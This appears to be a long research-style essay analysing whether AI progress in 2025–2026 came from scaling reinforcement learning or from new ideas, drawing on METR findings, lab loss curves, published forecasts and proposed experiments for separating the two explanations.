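| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(Each company measures loss on its own code, so the losses of Claude and GPT models are not comparable.)

The OpenAI rows are strong evidence that training after pretraining can produce a steep climb. o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points above it, with no real change in loss. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, gained only 10 points.

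The Claude rows complicate nostalgebraist's timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7 points above its predecessor with about the same loss, so Anthropic was already gaining from reasoning training more than six months before its trend break. nostalgebraist can reply that *large-scale* reinforcement learning caused the break, and that a 7-point gain, less than half of o1's, looks like the result of a small first attempt. That is plausible, but it needs evidence that Anthropic greatly increased its reinforcement learning in the second half of 2025.

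Scaled-up reinforcement learning may still explain the acceleration, even though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. As Ord's arithmetic showed, a lab can scale up reinforcement learning dramatically from a small base without visibly changing its overall training compute. METR saw separate compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning and would presumably have noticed a sudden increase in the latter, but it is hard to tell from the redacted report whether there was one.

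The slopes give nostalgebraist less support. Anthropic's AECI score has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before the break. OpenAI gained only about 16 ECI points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, long after its own speed-up. So Anthropic was improving about as fast before its break as OpenAI was after its own, and then nearly doubled its pace. The indexes differ (Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on AECI and 173 on ECI, by ptd's figure), but not by enough to close that gap. If the same training gain reached Anthropic later, either it added about twice as many points there or something else contributed.

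Anthropic also seems to have achieved this without enormous training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. This weakens the case that labs scaled just by buying more compute, but it has little bearing on whether they scaled by finding harder problems and better environments.

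Cotra's summary of METR's findings is compatible with both explanations. A mix of causes may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may be the main reason it has continued. nostalgebraist's argument is stronger for the start of the acceleration than for its continuation. It still has some force for the continuation, because OpenAI's steeper trend also lasted for about two years without much help from AI.

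### A jump at Mythos

Some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may have come from one unusually good model. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. One version that fits the data quite well has a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, it is 1.69 times as steep.

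If the trend is a jump plus a steeper slope, AI assistance would explain less of the speedup than if the trend is a slope 1.9 times as steep. Known methods could also plausibly cause the jump, because a larger model should score higher. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, though Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for one. However, adding a jump to a line never makes the fit worse, and METR's data are sparse, with very wide error bars. dprkay accepts that the whole pattern could be noise.

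A jump caused by model size is hard to reconcile with METR's statement about training compute. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the long-run compute trend while the recent Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models were well below it. McCandlish's statement does not settle this, because he was describing "most" of the year's models and Mythos could be an exception.

dprkay also finds that the Opus models have lately improved faster than the Mythos models, by about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29. The two lines would soon cross, so this cannot last. The Opus models may be catching up through distillation, by learning from the outputs of Mythos. In that case some of the steep slope comes from spreading one model's abilities to smaller ones, which is a known technique but not RLVR.

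Scores published after METR's assessment continue the steep trend. An internal Anthropic model from November reached 186.3 on AECI. ptd calculates that this was 4.5 points above the company's September model, a rate of about 27 points a year. That is evidence against a one-off jump in the spring. But 机器之心 reports that the November model's pretraining loss also fell sharply, so its higher score may be another jump from a better base model, and a series of such jumps would look much like a steeper slope.

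### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's acceleration appears in the pretraining loss of its base models, where Cotra and Denain found the break in February 2026. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40% over the test. A year of progress at the old rate, a loss reduction of 0.022 per year, would raise that to about 41%, and a year at the new rate of 0.156 would raise it to about 47%.

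The sevenfold speed-up depends on where the two lines are drawn. Other fits give a speed-up of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Some of the early flatness may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. If the newer models use fewer and longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so their loss per token looks worse than it should. That would hide some progress before 2024, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

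Capability scores apparently did not surge, although a fall in loss this steep should have made them do so. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI score was 10 points higher. If every such fall raised the score by 10 points, the new rate would add more than 50 points a year. That is a crude extrapolation from one pair of models, but METR finds no matching break in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI, which it uses in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

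Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a preliminary note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how effectively it uses additional output tokens. Improving the second ability can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. The ECI and the MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so they would reflect gains of either kind.

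If the METR researchers are right, a straight-line rise in the ECI can hide a change in what drives it. From 2024 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly by learning to reason at length on roughly the same base model. In 2026 the base model improved quickly, while gains from reasoning training may have slowed because reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up as easily. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, but it would explain why the ECI kept rising at about the same pace. A single technique, reasoning training, would then account for most of the climb in the first period and much less of it in the second.

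Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a related effect in November 2026. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they report that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A better base model can therefore do more of its reasoning between written tokens. If a newer model solves a problem with a shorter answer, the cause may be better pretraining rather than better reinforcement learning.

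A new reasoning method in GPT-6 Astra is another possible cause of OpenAI's recent gains. If the method is applied in a later stage of training, the loss curve cannot show whether it helped, because OpenAI measures loss on the base model.

### A backlog of research

The sharp bend in OpenAI's curve may have more to do with the years before 2026 than with 2026 itself. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that publicly known facts largely explain it. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, and the largest training runs take perhaps three or four months. That is enough time to fix the pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary research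 by humans, and then run a few progressively larger models on the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

It is hard to tell whether this explanation accounts for the size of the fall. At 0.156 a year, the loss would have dropped by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, as much as in five years at the old rate. Two years of backlog sounds too small for that, but the old rate is a poor guide to how much unused research had accumulated. It was slow because OpenAI was not getting its research into new base models. The larger training runs would also have added to the effect.

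Anthropic's loss curve is a better test of gw's explanation, because a company that never stalled should show less of a bend. METR found less of a bend when Anthropic published its losses. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. This fits gw's explanation well, but a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain any speedup in Anthropic's base models.

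On gw's reading, OpenAI's acceleration came from scaling a technique already in use, with no breakthrough in 2026 and little help from AI. This supports the general claim behind the scaling account, but the technique was pretraining, not RLVR. We also can't tell from Brockman's description whether the two years of research included a new idea.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also trains reasoning models and uses AI heavily in its research, but it reported no significant speed-up in its progress. The technology site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

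DeepMind's steady index counts against the view that AI assistance by itself doubles the pace of research, since having AI write most of the code was evidently not enough. The difference between companies could come from how DeepMind's researchers use AI, how strong its internal models are or how each company measures progress. The steady index also counts against the idea that scaling reinforcement learning will keep speeding up progress. It is compatible with a single speed-up when reasoning models arrived, which nostalgebraist describes at other companies, provided that DeepMind's came before the period it measured.

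DeepMind's account may already be changing. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but it is more recent.

One DeepMind model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab credited this to more compute and organisational investment. Of the accelerations in 2026, this is the one a company has most plainly attributed to scaling. It is also the smallest, consisting of one score above a trend that had not steepened.

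## Forecasts made in 2025 and how they have fared

It is easy to fit several causes to an acceleration after it has happened. Forecasts from 2025 are a harder test of those explanations because the forecasters didn't know what 2026 would bring. Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI labs, expected better environments to make reinforcement learning far more powerful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the existing trend already reflected steadily improving environments, so better ones would probably not speed it up. Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy, three of the best-known researchers in the field, thought current methods lacked something important.

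### Mechanize and the "GPT-3 moment"

In 2025 AI models could beat most software engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet engineers still had to supervise them closely. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) attributed this to the training data. They accepted that the learning algorithms were much less efficient than the human brain, but expected richer and more varied environments to produce general skills, as more text had done in pretraining. They argued that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough compute. Training for software work in 2025 also lacked suitable data, because most environments offered few tools and no way to work in a team.

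Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predicted that reinforcement learning would soon go through a change like the one GPT-3 brought to language models. Before GPT-3, developers pretrained a model and then tuned it for each task. GPT-3, trained at a much larger scale, could pick up a new task from a few examples and often beat the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues expected the change in reinforcement learning to come once labs trained models across thousands of varied environments.

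Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of nonstop work. Using a thousand times more compute would bring reinforcement learning roughly level with a frontier pretraining run, and would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the number of attempts per task and passes through the tasks stayed the same. They put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years, comparable to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

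To get that many tasks, Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training". The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically, which a grader can check by comparing the two. They called this the next paradigm in AI. By the definition used here, it is an extension of RLVR, with the same learning signal and many more problems, so their forecast fits the scaling account. They doubted that replication training would automate all work, because a model that could build software to a precise specification might still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

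In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu made their most precise prediction, that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They assumed attempts of 500,000 tokens, 64 attempts per task and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 of compute each time a lab trains on the task. Five uses would cost $2,400, so a lab that saved money on the task would waste expensive compute. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, which is a reason to treat the argument with some caution.

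### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed that RL environments would improve and that this would matter, but he argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that people were counting the improvement twice. Labs had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and he thought this explained a substantial part of the progress in that period. Anyone who extrapolates that progress is already assuming that environments will keep getting better.

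Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability index rises by 15 points a year and that 5 of those points come from better environments. A forecast of 15 points for next year then already includes about 5 from environments. Better environments push progress above the trend only if they add more than 5 points and everything else still adds about 10. Greenblatt argued more broadly that a straight trend consists of many advances that each look enormous to the people working on them. If those advances stopped, the trend would slow.

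He considered several ways he could be wrong:

- **Neglected environments.** If labs had got little value from good environments so far, and these were a much better use of money than the alternatives, progress would beat the trend. Greenblatt saw little public evidence of this. Otherwise, labs would be moving effort from other work that was nearly as productive.
- **AIs that build environments.** This could create a feedback loop, but he expected it to build up gradually. He guessed that AIs might need about three years to do most of the work on high-quality environments alone.
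- **Botched training runs.** Fixing them was unlikely to be worth more than a fourfold increase in compute, or about half a year of progress.
- **OpenAI's Olympiad technique.** Greenblatt thought it was probably real, but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering.

He also allowed for a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. He estimated that one arrives about every ten years, though he could accept seven or twenty. His examples were AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and perhaps the scaling of pretraining that began with GPT-1. He did not count reasoning models. If such breakthroughs arrive at random, once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is about 26%.

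In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days, which would bring models to two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. At the beginning of 2025 he had taken the possibility of a rapid climb from scaled-up reinforcement learning more seriously, and he lowered his estimates when it did not happen. By August he thought that full automation before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

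### What Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever thought was missing

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed all three researchers in autumn 2025. They are often grouped together as sceptics of scaling, but they named different gaps.

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, said in September that language models learn to imitate what people would say. In his view, they do not learn what will happen in the world when they act, and they have no goal there against which to judge their actions. He said they lacked continual learning, the ability to learn from the consequences of their own actions for as long as they operate. He also said that the field had no good methods for making a system generalise. He did not deny that language models were surprisingly capable, and he treated mathematics as a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of mathematical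 assumptions and can be given the goal of finding a proof.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated in October that agents that could work like a human employee were about a decade away, because current agents could not remember what someone had taught them and were not good enough at using computers. He complained that rewarding a long attempt only for its final answer was like "sucking supervision through a straw". He also doubted that AI would soon automate AI research, because coding models had helped him little with unusual code. But he considered reinforcement learning better than the imitation methods before it, and expected that in ten years labs would be training larger neural networks in broadly the same way. In his review of 2025, which Epoch AI quotes, he wrote that models trained on checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to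 humans".

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the central problem was that models generalise much worse than people do. In November he compared them to a student who becomes the best at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but who would probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He suspected that researchers were choosing training environments with the benchmarks in mind, which would make test scores rise faster than usefulness. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a human. But he thought existing methods could earn companies enormous revenues, and he clarified a few days later that scaling would keep producing improvements.

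### Scores on checkable tasks

The forecasts with numbers are the easiest to score.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: the time horizon doubles about every 170 days | It doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, with another big jump in early 2026 | Too slow |
| Greenblatt: the horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 4 times that on METR's tasks | About 20 times, by his own later estimate | Far too low |
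| Greenblatt: 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 | Not yet due, but he has since raised his estimate | Open |
| Erdil and colleagues: labs pay a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026 | Labs do not publish what they pay per task | Impossible to score from outside |
| Barnett and colleagues: reinforcement learning soon has a "GPT-3 moment" | The forecast had no date and no benchmark | Too vague |

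A horizon that doubles every 170 days grows about fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.5 months grows about elevenfold. In spring 2026, Greenblatt corrected his earlier forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, and expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes another forecaster's median estimate of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, which already looked too low by March.

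Greenblatt's argument about environments has held up better than his numbers. His reasons for expecting a faster 2026 included unexpectedly strong models, a large increase in training compute (probably mostly for pretraining) and better software for running agents. He also raised his estimate of how well reinforcement learning works, but he did not cite a sudden improvement in environments. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled contradicts his expectation of steady progress, though METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The industry's best ECI score, meanwhile, stayed on its trend until June 2026. His low estimate for botched training runs looks more doubtful if OpenAI's recovery from its pretraining problems explains much of the improvement in its base models.

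The best evidence for Mechanize's forecast comes from Greenblatt's own trials. He gave AI agents two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of guidance from him, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. He found AIs especially good at writing replacements for existing programs, the skill that replication training would teach. But nobody outside the labs knows how much replication training they have done.

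Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps both during and after training. A lab can train a model on the task, and the finished model can use test-time compute to write its own tests and correct its work until it passes them. A commenter on the forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* adds that these projects are easy to divide among many agents, and thinks this matters more than reinforcement learning for the longest ones. The mathematical results of 2026 also favour the scaling account, though there are similar doubts about what caused them.

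Labs have behaved as though environments were valuable. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. That total is little help in judging the price forecast, since it would buy about 400,000 tasks at $2,400 each or 10 million at $100. In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize itself. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) put the start-up's April valuation at $500 million, a third of the reported price. Google completed the hiring deal in September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

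Environments were still a common complaint. Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, criticised vendors in 2026 for poor environments, for not reading what models did in them and for not employing subject experts. A supporter of Mechanize can conclude from such complaints that the big jump is still to come. Greenblatt mocks this reasoning in his title, because a forecaster who blames every disappointment on bad environments can never be proved wrong.

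Some forecasters expected the gains from reinforcement learning to run out. Ord wrote that further large increases would soon be impractical, and *METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which progress slows in 2026 and returns to its older, seven-month doubling time in 2027. No general slowdown had appeared by December 2026. Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning, because better pretraining could have made up for weaker returns.

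### Scores on broad competence

Progress has been much less impressive where success is hard to check. Greenblatt reported in spring 2026 that AIs had poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that both were improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents. The AIs' bad choices were the biggest obstacle in his attempts to automate safety research. He suspects that judgement improves mainly through pretraining, or through reinforcement learning in the particular field. In November Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still described AIs as worse than humans at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can't be his video editor even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

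This fits Sutskever's diagnosis, and he was also right that scaling would continue to help. His forecast of 5 to 20 years is not due until 2030 at the earliest, and even then it will be hard to score because he gave no test for learning as well as a human.

Learning on the job, which Sutton and Karpathy both wanted, is still weak. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report of a September 2026 discussion among AI researchers, describes how Cursor tests its coding model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved. When developers instead make hundreds of small updates for a single company or task, supervised methods make the model lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

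So Sutton and Karpathy were right about a real gap, but the gap alone does not show that closing it requires a new idea. Erdil and colleagues had predicted that learning on the job would emerge from reinforcement learning in sufficiently rich environments. It is not yet clear which side is right.

Karpathy's doubts about AI research have fared worse. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It is too early to judge his ten-year estimate for agents that can replace an employee. Sutton's position is the hardest to score. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models but set no date, and RLVR already lets language models learn from their own attempts. Both his supporters and his critics could therefore count the successes of 2026 as evidence for their view.

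### Views in late 2026

Patel changed his mind because of mathematics. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, whereas AI labs mostly want methods that measurably work. Patient trial and error, combined with ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, should therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

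One objection was that somebody has to define a good measure of progress before an AI can improve it, and that this is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has good measures, such as pretraining loss on unseen text or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he funded, which compared pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic data. Patel's argument relies on scaling to produce automated researchers, which can then make whatever breakthroughs are still needed.

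Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that the second step will go quickly. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off a long feedback loop of self-improvement within three years using a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Long timelines like his are compatible with the scaling account. If progress depends mainly on compute and data, as Mechanize's essays argued, clever AI researchers cannot speed it up much without more of both.

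John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work on training models, discussed the same question in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. He thinks models' judgement and their limited ability to check themselves still hold research back. He leans towards the scaling account, with a large role for generalisation that nobody can predict. He recalls a feeling in OpenAI's early days that next-word prediction could not lead to intelligence, and that researchers would have to design a better objective. That precedent is a reason to be careful with claims that today's methods lack something essential.

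Millidge expects the same milestone in about five years. He credits much of the success of reinforcement learning to mid-training, in which models learn from large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He estimates that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to its final form, and that reinforcement learning then refines it. This is also a scaling explanation, but it gives RLVR a smaller role. Millidge worries that AI may excel at every task people turn into a training environment and still struggle with real work, though he thinks this is unlikely because he already sees some generalisation.

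O'Neill, who forecasts five to ten years, comes closest to the breakthrough account. He compares AI progress to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which depended on a series of separate inventions. In AI, reinforcement learning arrived when the returns to pretraining were diminishing. Greenblatt used a similar picture in 2025 to argue that the trend would probably continue, but O'Neill worries that the next invention might be one that language models trained in today's environments cannot find.

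## Evidence that would separate the two accounts

People still draw opposite conclusions from the 2026 results because each result could have several causes. The table compares the six cases covered so far. Its last two columns are reconstructions, because few people wrote down in advance what either account implied for a particular model.

| Case | Inputs that changed | What is public | Expected if scaling was enough | Expected if it took a new idea |
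|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 and o3, 2024 | Reinforcement learning, answer length and, for o3, tools. The base model barely changed | Scores, pretraining losses, and curves with few details of compute | More of o1's training keeps paying off in o3 | Much more pretraining cannot match the gain |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Reinforcement learning and answer length | The method, the base model and the cost of the R1-Zero run | The recipe works better as base models get stronger | The recipe fails until someone finds a missing ingredient |
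| The 2025 Olympiad | Training on proofs, thinking time and parallel agents | The proofs and the thinking time | Other labs reach gold with known methods | Only a lab with the new technique reaches gold |
| Open problems, 2026 | The model, thinking time and the number of agents | The proofs, some costs and some agent counts | Several labs advance together through harder problems | One lab suddenly pulls away |
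| Anthropic since late 2025 | AI assistance, staff, money, model size and probably training methods | Capability scores, some pretraining losses and METR's conclusions | The speed-up follows more reinforcement learning or better environments | The speed-up follows a change of method, whatever the compute |
| OpenAI's base models since February 2026 | The size of pretraining runs and two years of accumulated research | Losses and approximate dates | The loss falls about as far as the bigger runs imply | The loss falls much further than that |

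Both expectations in the first row came true. OpenAI reported that more of the same training kept improving performance in o3, and GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run did not match that performance. Both can hold because one column compares o3 with o1 and the other compares it with more pretraining.

More than one input changed in each of the six cases. R1-Zero came closest to changing only one, but its answers grew longer during training, so test-time compute changed too.

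### Why a steep curve is not enough

The S-curve for reinforcement learning showed that an unchanged method can produce a steep stretch, so steepness alone does not separate the two accounts. The curve's exact shape does not settle the question either. A sharp break suggests a new idea and smooth acceleration suggests steadily growing inputs, but when Epoch AI tried eight shapes on its four capability measures, the data could not identify a single best one. On each of the three measures that had sped up, several smoothly accelerating curves did well, as did separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Even a clear break might not reflect a new idea, because a lab can suddenly start using much more compute.

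### Experiments on one base model

The most direct test is to apply the old recipe at the new budget, starting from the same base model as the new recipe. The old recipe should achieve most of the gain if scaling explains it, but level off well short of it if the gain needed a new idea.

Developers already make this kind of comparison in pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a baseline recipe at several sizes and fitting a curve to its loss:

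loss = a × C^b + c

C is training compute, b is a negative number, and c is the floor the loss approaches with unlimited compute. The curve gives the compute the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss. Dividing that by the compute the new recipe used gives the new recipe's compute efficiency. Beam's developers accept a change only if it reliably raises compute efficiency across sizes, without making training less stable or hurting later evaluations.

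As an invented example, suppose b is −0.1 and the old recipe's loss at the lab's budget is 0.20 above the floor. If the new recipe gets to 0.18 above the floor, the old one would need (0.20 ÷ 0.18)^10, or about 2.9 times, as much compute to match it, which a rich lab could afford. If the new recipe gets to 0.10, the old one would need 1,024 times as much, which nobody could afford. If the new recipe gets below the floor, the old one could never match it, provided the fitted floor is right. For RLVR, a lab would use scores on held-back problems and a fitted ceiling instead of loss and a fitted floor.

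The main confounder is tuning. An old recipe may do badly at a larger budget because its settings were chosen for a smaller one, which is easy to fix. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers long thought SGD, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for training modern language models, until a later study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

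A lab can test whether hard problems drive the climb by removing them. It could replace the hardest fifth of its training problems with problems of medium difficulty and retrain the same base model with the same compute. A control run would replace a random fifth. If harder problems drive the climb, the first run should do clearly worse than the control, especially on hard problems held back from training. If a new method drives it, the first run should keep most of the gain.

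Hard problems also tend to need longer answers, come from different subjects and have less reliable checks, so removing them changes more than difficulty. Small models are a poor substitute for the real experiment. Li and colleagues' small model did better without the hardest band of problems, but a stronger model might have learned a lot from those problems.

A lab would hold test-time compute fixed by extending Ord's comparison at equal answer length, giving the old and new models the same tokens, attempts and tools at each of several budgets. If the performance gap between the models disappears, longer thinking explains the gain. Under both accounts, some gap should remain. If scaling is enough, the gap should widen gradually across successive models as training compute grows, whereas a new idea should produce most of it at once.

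This test measures the contribution of longer thinking better than it distinguishes between the two accounts. It is also confounded, because a short limit on answer length hides a model's skill at using long answers, and a better base model can do more with each token.

### Comparisons between labs

Replication tests whether a gain depended on an unpublished idea. Outsiders apply published methods to an open base model at a comparable budget and see how much of the gain they reproduce. Success favours the scaling account, while failure despite enough compute suggests a missing idea. DeepSeek's R1 is the best example so far, because it matched OpenAI's o1 on competition maths within months of o1's announcement. But replication can succeed for the wrong reason if the outsiders' data includes answers written by the original model. DeepSeek's pretraining data included answers from earlier OpenAI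 models. Replication can also fail because the outsiders lack good training problems or engineering skill.

Researchers could also compare timing by recording when each lab began large-scale RLVR, how quickly it increased the compute, and when its scores began to rise faster. If scaling is enough, each speed-up should follow a rise in reinforcement learning compute and roughly match it in size. A speed-up that follows a change of method while compute grows normally would be evidence for a new idea. nostalgebraist's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic has the dates of the speed-ups but lacks the labs' reinforcement learning budgets, which are not public. Any such comparison is also limited because there are few labs, they learn from one another, and they can release a model more than a year after the research behind it.

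### Transfer and early forecasts

To test transfer, researchers could have experts compare old and new models' answers on work that no script can grade, such as editing an argument or choosing a research question, without knowing which model wrote which answer. If ordinary RLVR caused a climb, the gains should be largest on checkable tasks and much smaller on this work. A new learning signal for work that is hard to check should produce large gains on both. The main confounder is better pretraining, which can also improve a model broadly. Experts may also favor answers for their style rather than their substance.

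Existing evidence leans towards narrow gains. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found an acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, which labs have deliberately targeted. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmark scores imply models can manage with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. However, these gaps combine the effect of automatic checks with that of everything else that makes real work messy. A proper test would separate these effects and track the same tasks that can't be checked automatically from before the acceleration.

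Forecasts made partway through a training run are useful because nobody can adjust them afterwards. The lab fits a curve to the results so far, records its prediction and finishes the run. A final score on the curve is evidence for scaling, while scores that rise well above it once the method changes are evidence for a new idea. ScaleRL's forecasts held up in a test of this kind, though mostly near the plateau. The main confounder is that early results often fit several curves with very different ceilings, so a miss may reflect a bad fit. Labs may also publish only the forecasts that came true.

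### Dividing credit when ingredients interact

Even perfect experiments may not give a single answer to how much of a gain came from each ingredient. Suppose a lab improves both its training recipe and its base model, and tests all four combinations. These scores are invented:

| | Old base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old recipe** | 40% | 50% |
| **New recipe** | 45% | 75% |

The total gain is 35 points, and two correct calculations divide the credit for it differently. If the lab changes the recipe first, the recipe adds 5 points and the base model then adds 30, so the recipe gets 14% of the credit. If the lab changes the base model first, that adds 10 points and the recipe then adds 25, so the recipe gets 71%.

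Ablations of the finished model don't solve the problem. Going back to the old recipe lowers the score by 25 points and going back to the old base model lowers it by 30, so the two changes get credit for 55 points when the total gain was 35. The Shapley method averages each change's contribution over every possible order, and gives the recipe 15 points and the base model 20. These shares always add up to the total gain, but they don't show the most important fact in the table, which is that 20 of the 35 points appear only when the lab makes both changes.

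RLVR probably involves a large interaction of this kind. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward before any such training. Someone who credits the recipe with all of o1's gain and someone who credits the base model may therefore predict the same result for every experiment.

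### Attempts to divide the credit

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used the Shapley method to divide the credit for progress in image recognition, and attributed about 45% to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of training compute, release period, company and anything specific to the model. Compute explained 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The compute behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold, while progress shared across the industry was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase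 in compute.

Away from the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

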